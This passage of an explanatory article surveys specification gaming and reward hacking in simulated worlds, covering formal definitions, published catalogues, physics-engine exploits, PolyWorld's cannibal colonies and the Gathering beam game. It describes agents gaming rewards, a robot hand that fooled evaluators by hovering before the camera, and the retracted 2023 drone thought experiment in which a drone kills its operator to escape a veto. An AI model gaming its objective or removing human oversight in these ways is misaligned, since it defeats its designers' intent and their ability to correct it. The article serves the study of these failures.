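# Specification gaming and harm to other agents in simulated physics environments

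## What specification gaming is, and when harm to another agent is a means

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the task's designer intended. The term is used in machine learning, where a program often learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, and the behaviour that scores best may be one nobody wanted. Many researchers call it reward hacking. It is common in simulated physical worlds, where a physics engine (the program that computes motion, contact and forces) lets a learner easily try millions of movements, including some that no designer would have thought to forbid.

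Some simulated environments contain more than one agent, and a learner may score well while blocking a rival, knocking it over or living off it. This looks like aggression, which is why people retell such cases. How much the resemblance matters depends on what the harm contributed to the score.

### Learning from a reward

Agents in these simulations are usually trained by reinforcement learning. For example, a four-legged robot might have to learn to walk. At each time step, the simulated world has a *state*, which includes the position and speed of every joint and which feet touch the ground. The robot's controller picks an *action*, such as a set of forces to apply at the joints. The physics engine then computes the next state, and a *reward function* written by the designer returns a number, perhaps the distance covered in that step. The controller's rule for picking actions is called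 its *policy*, usually written π. The policy starts out more or less random, and training changes it by making an action more probable when high rewards tend to follow it.

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1, the quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is the discounted sum

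G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Most simulations involve chance, so the algorithm uses the average of G over many runs, which is the value of the policy, J(π). The transition function T(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. In a physics simulation, the engine computes this function.

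The designer's purpose can influence the policy only through the reward function and the training environment. Anything the designer leaves out of both has no effect on what the agent learns.

Simulated evolution has the same weakness. A program generates a population of candidate designs, scores each with a *fitness function*, and copies the high scorers with random changes into the next generation. The fitness function serves as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to build an oscillator on real circuitry rather than in simulation. The fitness function rewarded any output that looked stable over a two-millisecond sample. Some of the winning circuits did not oscillate by themselves, but picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

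### What the designer measures and what the designer wants

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, illustrate the idea with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top, and collected the reward without stacking the blocks.

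The height of that face was a *proxy reward*, the measurable reward the agent trains on. The *true reward* measures what the designer wanted, here a red block resting on a blue one. Researchers use it to evaluate an agent, not to train it, often because the agent would have little chance of learning from it. Dharna and colleagues give the dungeon game NetHack as an example. Wins are so rare that an untrained agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters for points, without progressing towards the end of the game. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

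Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores strictly better than another on the proxy and strictly worse on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen score 0, though their true values are 1 and 2. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything omitted matters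 no more in total than any single thing that remains. If a designer cares whether other agents get hurt but writes a reward with no term for it, the safety of that omission depends on how much the harm matters compared with what the reward includes.

Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, so it does not establish whether a given agent has done anything wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold for judging that. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a driving task. For language models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploits that a model learns during training from a finished model's gaming of a flawed task. This difference is usually small for simulated robots, since researchers mostly judge them in the environment where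 they trained.

All these definitions depend on what the designer intended, and designers do not always have an intention that covers the case. Krakovna and colleagues place the upturned block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in 2016 and helped win the game. They concede that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of surprise.

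### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the world

The Lego arm broke no rule of its simulated world. The fault was in what earned points, which makes it a *reward flaw*. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Rewarding travel was reasonable enough, but the simulated physics allowed a way of travelling that the designer had assumed was impossible. This is an *environment flaw*. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs are less trivial than they look. The designer held a false belief about the world, probably without ever putting it into words, and designers of real systems hold false beliefs too.

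The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of flaw need different repairs. According to Dharna and colleagues, the repair for a reward flaw is generally to change what earns reward, and for an environment flaw it is usually to fix the bug or add the missing constraint. They also admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the world jointly specify the task.

### How other agents look to a learner

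Suppose a second agent shares the world. The next state depends on both agents' actions, so the transition function is now T(s, a, a_other). Each agent has its own reward function, and the problem becomes a two-player game.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, who studied contests between simulated humanoid robots, showed how this collapses into an ordinary learning problem when the second agent's policy is fixed. A fixed policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. One can therefore draw the other agent's action from that rule and substitute it:

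T_a(s, a) = T(s, a, a_other), with a_other drawn from π_other in state s.

The same substitution makes the learner's reward a function of its own action and the states before and after it. The result is a single-agent problem in a slightly more complicated environment, because T_a now includes the other agent's reactions as well as gravity and friction. The learner discovers how a rival responds to a shove in the same way it discovers how a box slides.

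The reduced problem omits one part of the two-player game, the other agent's reward function. That agent can lose everything without changing any number the learner trains on. Its losses affect training in only two cases. The learner's own reward may include them, as in a *zero-sum* game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. Or they may affect the learner through the environment, because a damaged partner is less useful or an injured rival retaliates.

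Retaliation is harder to learn about, though, if the opponent is also learning, because the substitution above then holds only for the moment. As the opponent's policy changes, T_a changes with it, and most training methods ignore the learner's own influence on that change. Dharna and colleagues describe a case without physics, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Agents that trained independently betrayed each other continually. Agents whose algorithm took account of how their moves would alter the opponent's learning arrived at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and betraying only a player who had betrayed them. They held back because betrayal now lowered their own long-term reward, not because they were rewarded for the other player's welfare.

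### Three relations between harm and reward

Harm to an agent here means a loss in its own reward, its health in the simulation or its ability to act. For example, a simulated robot is harmed when another pins it to the floor. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything.

Sometimes the reward function directly rewards harm to another agent. In a zero-sum wrestling match, one agent gains what the other loses, so an agent that throws its opponent is doing what its designer asked. The way it wins may still involve specification gaming, but the opponent's loss alone is not evidence of that.

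Harm can also be a *means* to a reward that contains no term for it. For example, a robot might earn points for carrying boxes through a doorway while a second robot is standing in it. If knocking down the second robot clears the way, training will tend to produce a policy that does so, even though the reward doesn't refer to that robot. Harm can instead be a *side effect*, as when the first robot turns with its box and knocks down a bystander that was not in its way.

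One can test whether harm is a means or a side effect by preventing it and checking whether the reward falls. The intervention has to act on the victim and leave the learner's actions available, for instance by making the bystander impossible to knock over or by letting the box pass through it. Forbidding the carrier to turn round would also protect the bystander, but it would lower the reward for reasons unrelated to the harm. If the reward falls while the learner's policy is held fixed, the harm was producing reward. If the learner then retrains and recovers its old score by another route, the harm was a means, but not a necessary one.

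In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome instead of preventing it. An agent intended an outcome if another action would serve the agent just as well once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but he would still have one if only the car's destruction were guaranteed. He therefore intended the payment and not the damage to the car. The definition also counts intermediate steps towards a goal as intended, which makes it relevant to harm as a means.

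The two tests can give different results when an agent has several reasons. Someone who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax might not give for any one of these reasons alone. If they got the tax saving without donating, they would still donate, but if the saving were removed, they might not. Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of outcomes together and count only the smallest sets that pass. The prevention test detects a partial reason directly, as a partial fall in reward.

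Ward and colleagues also propose inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour, by fixing the outcome and watching whether the agent changes course. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that had always trained with a coin at the far right of the level kept running right even when experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it. They conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. However, the behavioural definition matches their original one only for an agent that responds optimally to every change. A trained policy with frozen weights may carry on simply because it is inflexible. For simulated agents, it is safer to measure the reward, which doesn't require a view on whether a policy can intend anything. A person can also be guilty of harm that is only a side effect. The legal notion of indirect intent covers the almost certain by-products of what a person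 set out to do, and Bob would be guilty under it.

All this presupposes that there was harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing how well off someone is with how well off they would have been had the agent taken a default action, and counting only the shortfalls. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both leave 80 percent alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1 and the first treatment's is zero. The calculation uses the patient's utility, which the agent may be unaware of, as is a learner whose reward has no term for other agents.

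Whether an action counts as harm then depends heavily on the default it is compared with. Every competitor in a race makes the others worse off than an empty track would, so the sensible baseline for ramming is a rival who drives normally. Philosophers also dispute whether harm should be defined by this kind of comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) develops a rival account, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes both. On the causal account, a decision harms someone if it is a cause of harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. If two cars ram a third at the same instant, and either blow would have wrecked it, it is hard to blame either driver on the counterfactual account. Such collisions are possible in a simulator, but the simpler counterfactual comparison is usually enough for a single learner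 among fixed opponents.

### The boat in the lagoon

The test can be applied to the best-known case of specification gaming, which comes from the video game CoastRunners. The first-hand account is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. (Dharna and colleagues retell it as an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents on games.) Players understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

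The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It didn't need to finish the race to score, on average, about 20 percent more than human players.

The boat's circling is reward hacking by any of the definitions above if we take human play as the base policy and finishing the race as the true reward. The flaw is mainly in the reward, though Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon.

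Suppose the other boats became intangible, so that the agent's boat passed through them, and nothing else changed. The three targets would still reappear and still give points. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any points for collisions, and if crashes slowed the boat, its score would go up without them. The collisions are therefore a side effect. OpenAI reported no experiment of this kind, so this conclusion is inferred from the scoring rule rather than measured, but the rule makes any other conclusion unlikely. The post also doesn't report how the crashes affected the other boats.

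A small change to the game would make the same collisions a means to a higher score. If rival boats could also knock over the targets, and a few of them strayed into the lagoon, the agent would lose each target they hit. A crash that put a rival out of action would then raise the agent's score, even though the reward function would be unchanged and still contain no term for other boats.

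## The published catalogues and the physics exploits they record

CoastRunners is one of several dozen cases that researchers have collected since 2018. Most involve a single agent alone in a simulated world. They show how an optimiser finds a fault in a reward or a physics engine, and cases with several agents often involve the same kinds of fault.

### Three collections

The oldest of the three main collections, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020), covers simulated evolution, which its compilers call digital evolution. They sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and drew 32 anecdotes from them. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. The compilers call the collection fact-checked, by which they seem to mean that they consulted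 the original scientists. They do not report rerunning any experiment.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its stories into four groups. Two of these, misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs, correspond roughly to reward flaws and environment flaws. The other two cover valid solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble those found in nature, and most of the stories in them are not specification gaming.

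Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started a public spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, in April 2018 with 30 entries. She merged lists that Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others had been keeping, and anyone can propose an addition through a form. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. A copy from April 2024 has 62 entries, the newest based on a paper from 2021. Krakovna edits the summaries and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising or clumsy. Each entry names a source. Many of the sources are research papers, but a tweet is the source for the entry on a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no rear bumpers to register a collision.

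Dharna and colleagues compiled *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel to the 2018 paper, extending it from evolution to machine learning in general. They asked for accounts on social media and through their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who had told them such stories before. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. The collection has 26 accounts, with an appendix that gives the source of each. Ten come from the public record, and the compilers count 16 as new, though "new" can mean fresh testimony or detail about an old result. One of the 16 concerns CycleGAN, an image-translation network that encoded a hidden copy of an aerial photograph in the map it generated. Krakovna's spreadsheet already included that case, from a 2017 paper.

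The three totals can't be added together because the catalogues share entries. Fourteen of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* credit Lehman and colleagues, and six of the 26 newer accounts are also in the spreadsheet. The catalogues also share compilers, since Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*.

### Entries that involve another agent

Ten of the 62 entries in the April 2024 copy of the spreadsheet describe an exploit that works on or against another player, creature or game character. This count is based on the spreadsheet's descriptions, not the original papers.

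| Entry | Setting | Effect on the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko (fleet) | Competition between designed war fleets | Beat rival fleets with a mass of motionless ships |
| Football | Football video game | Drew the goalkeeper away to take a throw-in |
| Hide-and-seek | Physics engine | Removed ramps that the seekers needed |
| Indolent Cannibals | PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulation | Parents ate their offspring |
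| Overkill | Elevator Action, a video game | Killed the first enemy over and over |
| Player Disappearance | Ice hockey video game | Made an opposing player vanish |
| Q*bert (cliff) | Video game | Lured an enemy over the edge |
| Superweapons | Elite Dangerous, a video game | Attacked players with overpowered weapons |
| Tic-tac-toe memory bomb | Contest between programs | Crashed opponents by exhausting their memory |
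| World Models | Learned imitation of the game Doom | Kept monsters from firing |

The table omits seven borderline entries. In four, an opponent is present or implied but no effect on it is described: the CoastRunners boat, a Go program that passes forever, a Pong player that bounces the ball back and forth, and strategy-game programs that crash the game. In two more, the agent earned reward for actions that only looked like shooting a spider or catching a suspect. In the last, the agent fooled a human judge outside the simulation. Including all seven would bring the count to 17. But Superweapons may not belong on the list, since it is described as the result of a network fault, with no mention of an objective being gamed.

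In all ten cases the other agent loses health, a contest or some ability to act. Only the hide-and-seek agents were trained in the kind of engine used for robotics research. Most of the other cases come from games, where harming an opponent is often part of the task.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that set the forces at their joints. The bodies and the networks evolved together. Sims wanted the creatures to walk or crawl, and scored each one by its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking or crawling. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

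A simplified case shows why height paid. Suppose a rigid, uniform tower of height L tips over without its foot slipping. Its centre of mass starts L/2 above the foot and ends L/2 to one side of it. Averaged over ten seconds, its horizontal speed is

(L/2) / 10 = L/20.

A ten-metre tower therefore scores half a metre per second without moving a joint, and a twenty-metre tower scores twice that. Any mutation that makes the body taller raises the score at once, whereas a rudimentary leg may achieve nothing until a controller can use it. Sims closed the loophole by giving each creature time to fall and settle before scoring began.

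The exploit later reappeared in reinforcement learning. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, when David Ha let an agent modify its own body in 2018, it developed extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and found that fixing one loophole in a score can open another. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that cleared about 7 centimetres, but also some tall towers that never moved. He then switched to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The creature that evolved had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot high into the air. Its score was nearly ten times better than before, but Krcah couldn't tell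 why from the numbers alone and found the reason by watching the creatures.

None of this breaks a law of physics. The scores measured speed and height, while the experimenters wanted particular ways of achieving them.

### Energy from errors in the engine

Other creatures did exploit false physics. An engine computes motion in short steps of time, and the simplest way to do this, Euler's method, assumes that velocity stays constant within each step. For slow movements the error is small. For fast ones it accumulates, as the textbook example of a weight on an ideal spring shows. If the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω and each step lasts Δt, every step multiplies the energy of the oscillation by

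1 + (ωΔt)².

At ωΔt = 0.1 the weight's energy grows by 1 percent per step, reaching 2.7 times its original value after a hundred steps. Sims's engine used Euler's method when the task was swimming. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, bred for jumping, triggered a fault in the collision code by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which threw them into the air.

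In 2013 Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that gained energy from the floor. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. A cell moving downwards at speed v travels a distance vΔt between collision checks, so with a long step it could be above the ground at one check and inside it at the next. The engine then pushed the cell out with an upward force, giving the robot energy without any work on its part. By repeating this cycle, the robot vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers responded by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

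In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to stop simulated aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on the drums to bring it to a stop. Feldt expected a good program to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Some programs created forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force and gave a perfect score.

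Feldt's score took account of the pilot, but this did not help because a force that would have been disastrous registered as zero. A penalty for harm does not work if the optimiser can make the harm measure as zero.

Fixing a simulator does not always end the exploits. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which William Punch ran with a group of physicists. The program placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next search violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

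### The table, the block and the camera

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block across a table to a target position but moved the table instead. The source is a 2018 bug report about an environment in Gym, OpenAI's library of training tasks. The arm learned by hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the block ended up, so it could easily learn from an accidental shove to the table. The reward evidently depended on the block's position, and nobody had fixed the table in place.

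The Lego arm that turned its block upside down did not exploit a bug either. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue block. A designer could easily leave out one of these conditions, because a person stacking blocks would never think of them. They add that a weaker learning algorithm might not find the flip and might end up closer to what the designer wanted. A flawed reward can therefore look sound until someone uses it to train a better algorithm.

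Because it is hard to write down every condition, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017 to learn the reward from people. A person periodically chose which of two short video clips showed the agent coming closer to the goal, and the program inferred a reward function from these choices. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while evaluators watched from a single viewpoint. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, according to its account quoted by Dharna and colleagues.

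In this case the error came from the evaluators, who misjudged what they saw, and not from the physics. The learned reward reproduced their mistake. Positions that looked like a grasp won more comparisons, so training moved the policy towards them. This did not require a plan to deceive the evaluators, though several accounts suggest one by describing the hand as tricking or fooling people.

### Are these only simulator bugs?

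The objection that these cases reflect crude simulators and have little bearing on real machines is right about only some of them. A robot with the floor-sinking gait would get nowhere on a real floor, which supplies no free energy, and the twitching swimmers and carrier-landing programs would fail as well. The other cases could also arise outside simulation, because real towers fall over, many real tables can be pushed, and cameras on real robots have blind spots.

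For the exploits that do depend on a bug, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is the designer's false belief about the world, which they call a failure of abstraction. Their example outside a simulator is a system for optimising road traffic. Its designers might assume, without considering it, that the traffic-routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently capable agent might find one. The example is hypothetical, so it shows only that the problem could arise.

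The stronger evidence comes from experiments on physical equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center. However, it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to write down a restriction against this because it was so obvious to an engineer. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

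In an older example, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, rather than in a simulator, to distinguish two signal frequencies. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also performed worse when Thompson disabled elements of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit. Like the evolved radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, the circuit used physical effects that its designer had not considered.

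The reply therefore correctly explains how designers go wrong, but it does not show that a particular exploit will carry over from a simulator to hardware. Exploits that need a bug usually won't. Harm to other agents could still carry over, because blocking a rival's path or knocking it over needs no bug and is also possible with real bodies.

### What the anecdotes can and cannot establish

None of the collections shows how common specification gaming is. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many training runs could have produced an exploit and didn't, and nobody has counted them. Sixty-two cases would be more alarming from a hundred projects than from a million. Lehman and colleagues did not measure prevalence and say a survey of practitioners could be a start, but they suggest that misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in their field. Dharna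 and colleagues similarly conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Both claims are plausible, and the compilers know their fields well, but the collections are poor evidence for them because both teams had asked for surprises, and stories that could be seen as unsafe were especially welcome in the 2026 call.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers usually fix a loophole, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result. Many exploits are therefore never published, and the catalogues probably miss most of the dull ones and contain too many of the entertaining ones. The effect on the count of ten entries with another agent is unknown. A program that attacks its rivals makes a good story, which would push the count up, but many standard training tasks have only one agent, which would keep it down.

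A single well-documented anecdote can still show that an exploit is possible and how it works. The evidence is stronger when unrelated methods produce similar results. Antoine Cully and colleagues used evolution to find gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, including one in which its feet never touched the ground. They thought this impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Years later, Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed a rule that ended a simulated humanoid's trial when it fell over. Their algorithm, which combined reinforcement learning with a search for varied behaviour, found a way for the humanoid to slide on its hips with its feet almost always in the air.

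Retelling also introduces errors. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward given to the agent, while OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. The Q*bert exploit in the table also has two versions. Lehman and colleagues report that the agent baited an enemy into jumping off the platform along with it, and that a bug stopped the game from deducting a life. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent earns enough points from each kill to gain an extra life. The difference matters because the fault is in the program in the first version and in the scoring in the second.

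### The simulated drone of 2023

The best-known story of an AI system attacking a person in a simulation describes an event that never happened. The story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, according to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. The blogger Simon Willison (2023) preserved the relevant passage from the Society's published highlights. It described a "simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human gave the final go or no-go. In this account, the drone had been trained to prefer destroying the missiles, and it treated the no-go decisions as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

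DroneXL (2023) quoted Hamilton's explanation that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", even when the operator told it not to. In Sahara Reporters' *US Air Force Denies Simulated Test* (2023), Hamilton also said that "we trained the system" not to kill the operator, by deducting points for doing so, and that it then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to hold it back.

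The story spread quickly on social media, and the Air Force denied it. "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation," spokesperson Ann Stefanek said on 2 June, as quoted in Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Society added a correction to its website the same day, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. A fuller version of the correction, which Gizmodo reproduced, said that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. It also quoted him as saying "We've never run that experiment" and adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

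These explanations are not entirely consistent, because Stefanek also suggested that Hamilton's comments had been taken out of context, which is different from saying that he misspoke. But the Air Force and Hamilton both said that no such simulation took place, and the Society corrected its report. Hamilton's retraction is the better evidence, because the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story. In its original passage, the Society also didn't identify a simulator, learning algorithm or date that anyone could have checked.

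As a thought experiment, the story is a clear case of harm as a means, since the drone gains points by removing the person who withholds them. The communication tower shows how a penalty might discourage one strategy but leave another available. Whether killing the operator would increase the drone's reward depends on how permission works. Suppose there are N missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator allows the drone to destroy a fraction p of them, for a reward of pN. If the drone may fire unless it receives a no-go, removing the operator raises its reward to N. If it may fire only after receiving a go, removing the operator reduces its reward to zero, and training would favour keeping the operator alive. The Society's passage mentions a human who gives the final go or no-go, but it doesn't specify which arrangement Hamilton had in mind.

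Describing the drone as "realizing" and deciding also obscures what training would have required. The simulation would have needed an operator with a location, whom a weapon could hit, and the drone would have had to attack that operator during training, probably many times, before the algorithm could learn that attacking increased the reward. The story does not appear in the April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* or among the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected.

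## Simulated ecologies: living off offspring and attacking rivals

The organisms of PolyWorld killed one another in an actual simulation, unlike the drone in Hamilton's story. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes a program written at Apple Computer to see whether complex animal behaviour could evolve without being programmed in. PolyWorld uses simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, and its physics is rudimentary. The organisms are simple polygons that move on a plane, eat food they overlap, and can mate with or attack each other when they touch.

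### The energy rules of PolyWorld

Each organism has a small neural network for a brain. Its genes fix the network's layout, and the connection strengths change during its life. The inputs are a strip of pixels showing the world from the organism's position, its current energy level and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the visual field and the brightness of a patch on the front of the body.

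Every action costs energy, and so does running the brain. An organism has two stores of energy. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only one of them, the *health-energy*. When that reaches zero the organism dies and turns into a piece of food, worth whatever is left in the other store. A victim can therefore die while it is still well worth eating. To attack, an organism has to overlap its victim and activate its fighting neuron above a threshold. The victim then loses

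k × activation × health-energy × strength × size,

where the four factors all belong to the attacker and k is a constant for the whole world. Mating also requires overlap, but both organisms have to activate their mating neurons.

The program used a fitness score only early in a run, when it could keep the population up by breeding from organisms that did well on a rough mixture of eating, mating, moving, living out their life span and dying with energy in reserve. Once a population could replace itself through its own births, the program stopped doing this, and selection depended only on leaving descendants. From then on the energy rules in effect served as the reward function, so a mistake in those rules was a mistake in the specification.

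### Newborns that cost nothing

The early versions contained such a mistake. A newborn started life with a good supply of energy, and its parents didn't have to give up any of their own to provide it. Let b be the energy a newborn starts with, p the energy its parents hand over, and w the energy that a group spends on mating, killing and eating. If the group eats the newborn straight away, its energy changes by at most

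b − p − w.

If p is zero, the group makes a net gain whenever b is larger than w. This is a flaw in the environment, much like the simulated floor that gave Cheney's soft robots free energy.

The populations that evolved under these rules hardly moved. Organisms stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate them. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". According to his later web page, *Polyworld Movies*, he got only this kind of population for a while, "to the point that it began to worry me".

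To test whether the colonies evolved because their members could eat their offspring, Yaeger changed the program so that dead organisms left no food. Colonies of the same kind still evolved. He concluded that the main advantage of staying put was a ready supply of mates, and that food was secondary.

Retellings usually leave out the test in which the food was taken away. Krakovna's spreadsheet describes parents eating their offspring, and *Polyworld Movies* stresses that "children became an excellent energy source", although it also says that the organisms were more like lazy maters. The 1994 paper is a better source because it reports the result of that test.

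Still, the test leaves the role of the killing unclear, because Yaeger stopped the organisms from eating carcasses but not from killing each other. He doesn't say whether they kept killing when they couldn't eat the dead. They may well have, since an organism close enough to mate with a neighbour is also close enough to attack it. In that case, much of the killing was a side effect of crowding, and the food was an added benefit. He gives no counts of deaths or runs, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

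The fix was to take a newborn's starting energy from its parents. A gene now set the fraction of its energy that each parent gave, and the newborn started with the sum of the two contributions. This made p equal to b in the formula above, so parents could only lose energy by eating their young. Yaeger reports that the behaviour then occurred only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where organisms with poor control of their movements tended to collect, sometimes for long periods. According to the web page, clusters and moving swarms still appeared after the change, but the static colonies did not return.

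The colonies survived the loss of their food but not the loss of free energy at birth, probably because eating was only one way to use the free energy. A newborn with a full store could live and mate for some time without eating, and its offspring would also start with full stores. A family could therefore stay in one spot for generations with no food supply. Once parents had to supply their offspring's energy, the colony needed energy from outside, and some organisms had to go and find it. Yaeger doesn't make this argument, but it fits both of his results.

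Organisms in PolyWorld still fought each other after the repair. In one later world with deadly edges, they evolved to turn in circles, which kept them from falling off. Their readiness to fight rose and fell in waves across whole populations, and Yaeger compared the pattern to tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In other runs, some organisms sped away when attacked or fought only in response, which used less energy than fighting all the time. Another population ran endlessly round the edge of the world and fed partly on runners that had died along the way.

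### Gathering: apples and a beam

In PolyWorld, a bad energy rule can favour colonies that kill, but the simulation is so complex that it is hard to say what the killing achieved. This is easier to see in a much simpler environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, placed two reinforcement learners in a grid world called Gathering, where they collected apples. This is not a physics simulation either. Each apple gave a reward of 1, then vanished and reappeared after a fixed number of frames, N_apple. An agent could also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent hit twice was out of the game for N_tagged frames. The hit itself did not change either agent's reward.

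DeepMind built Gathering to study conflict, so aggression by its agents did not go against the designers' intention and is not specification gaming. The game is useful here because its reward has no term for the other player. If agents learn to shoot, they can only have learned it because it helps them collect apples.

A simple model shows when shooting should pay. Suppose that s apples appear per step, that a single agent can collect at most c per step, and that two agents share the supply equally. An agent gets min(c, s/2) per step with its rival present and min(c, s) without it. Removing the rival is therefore worth

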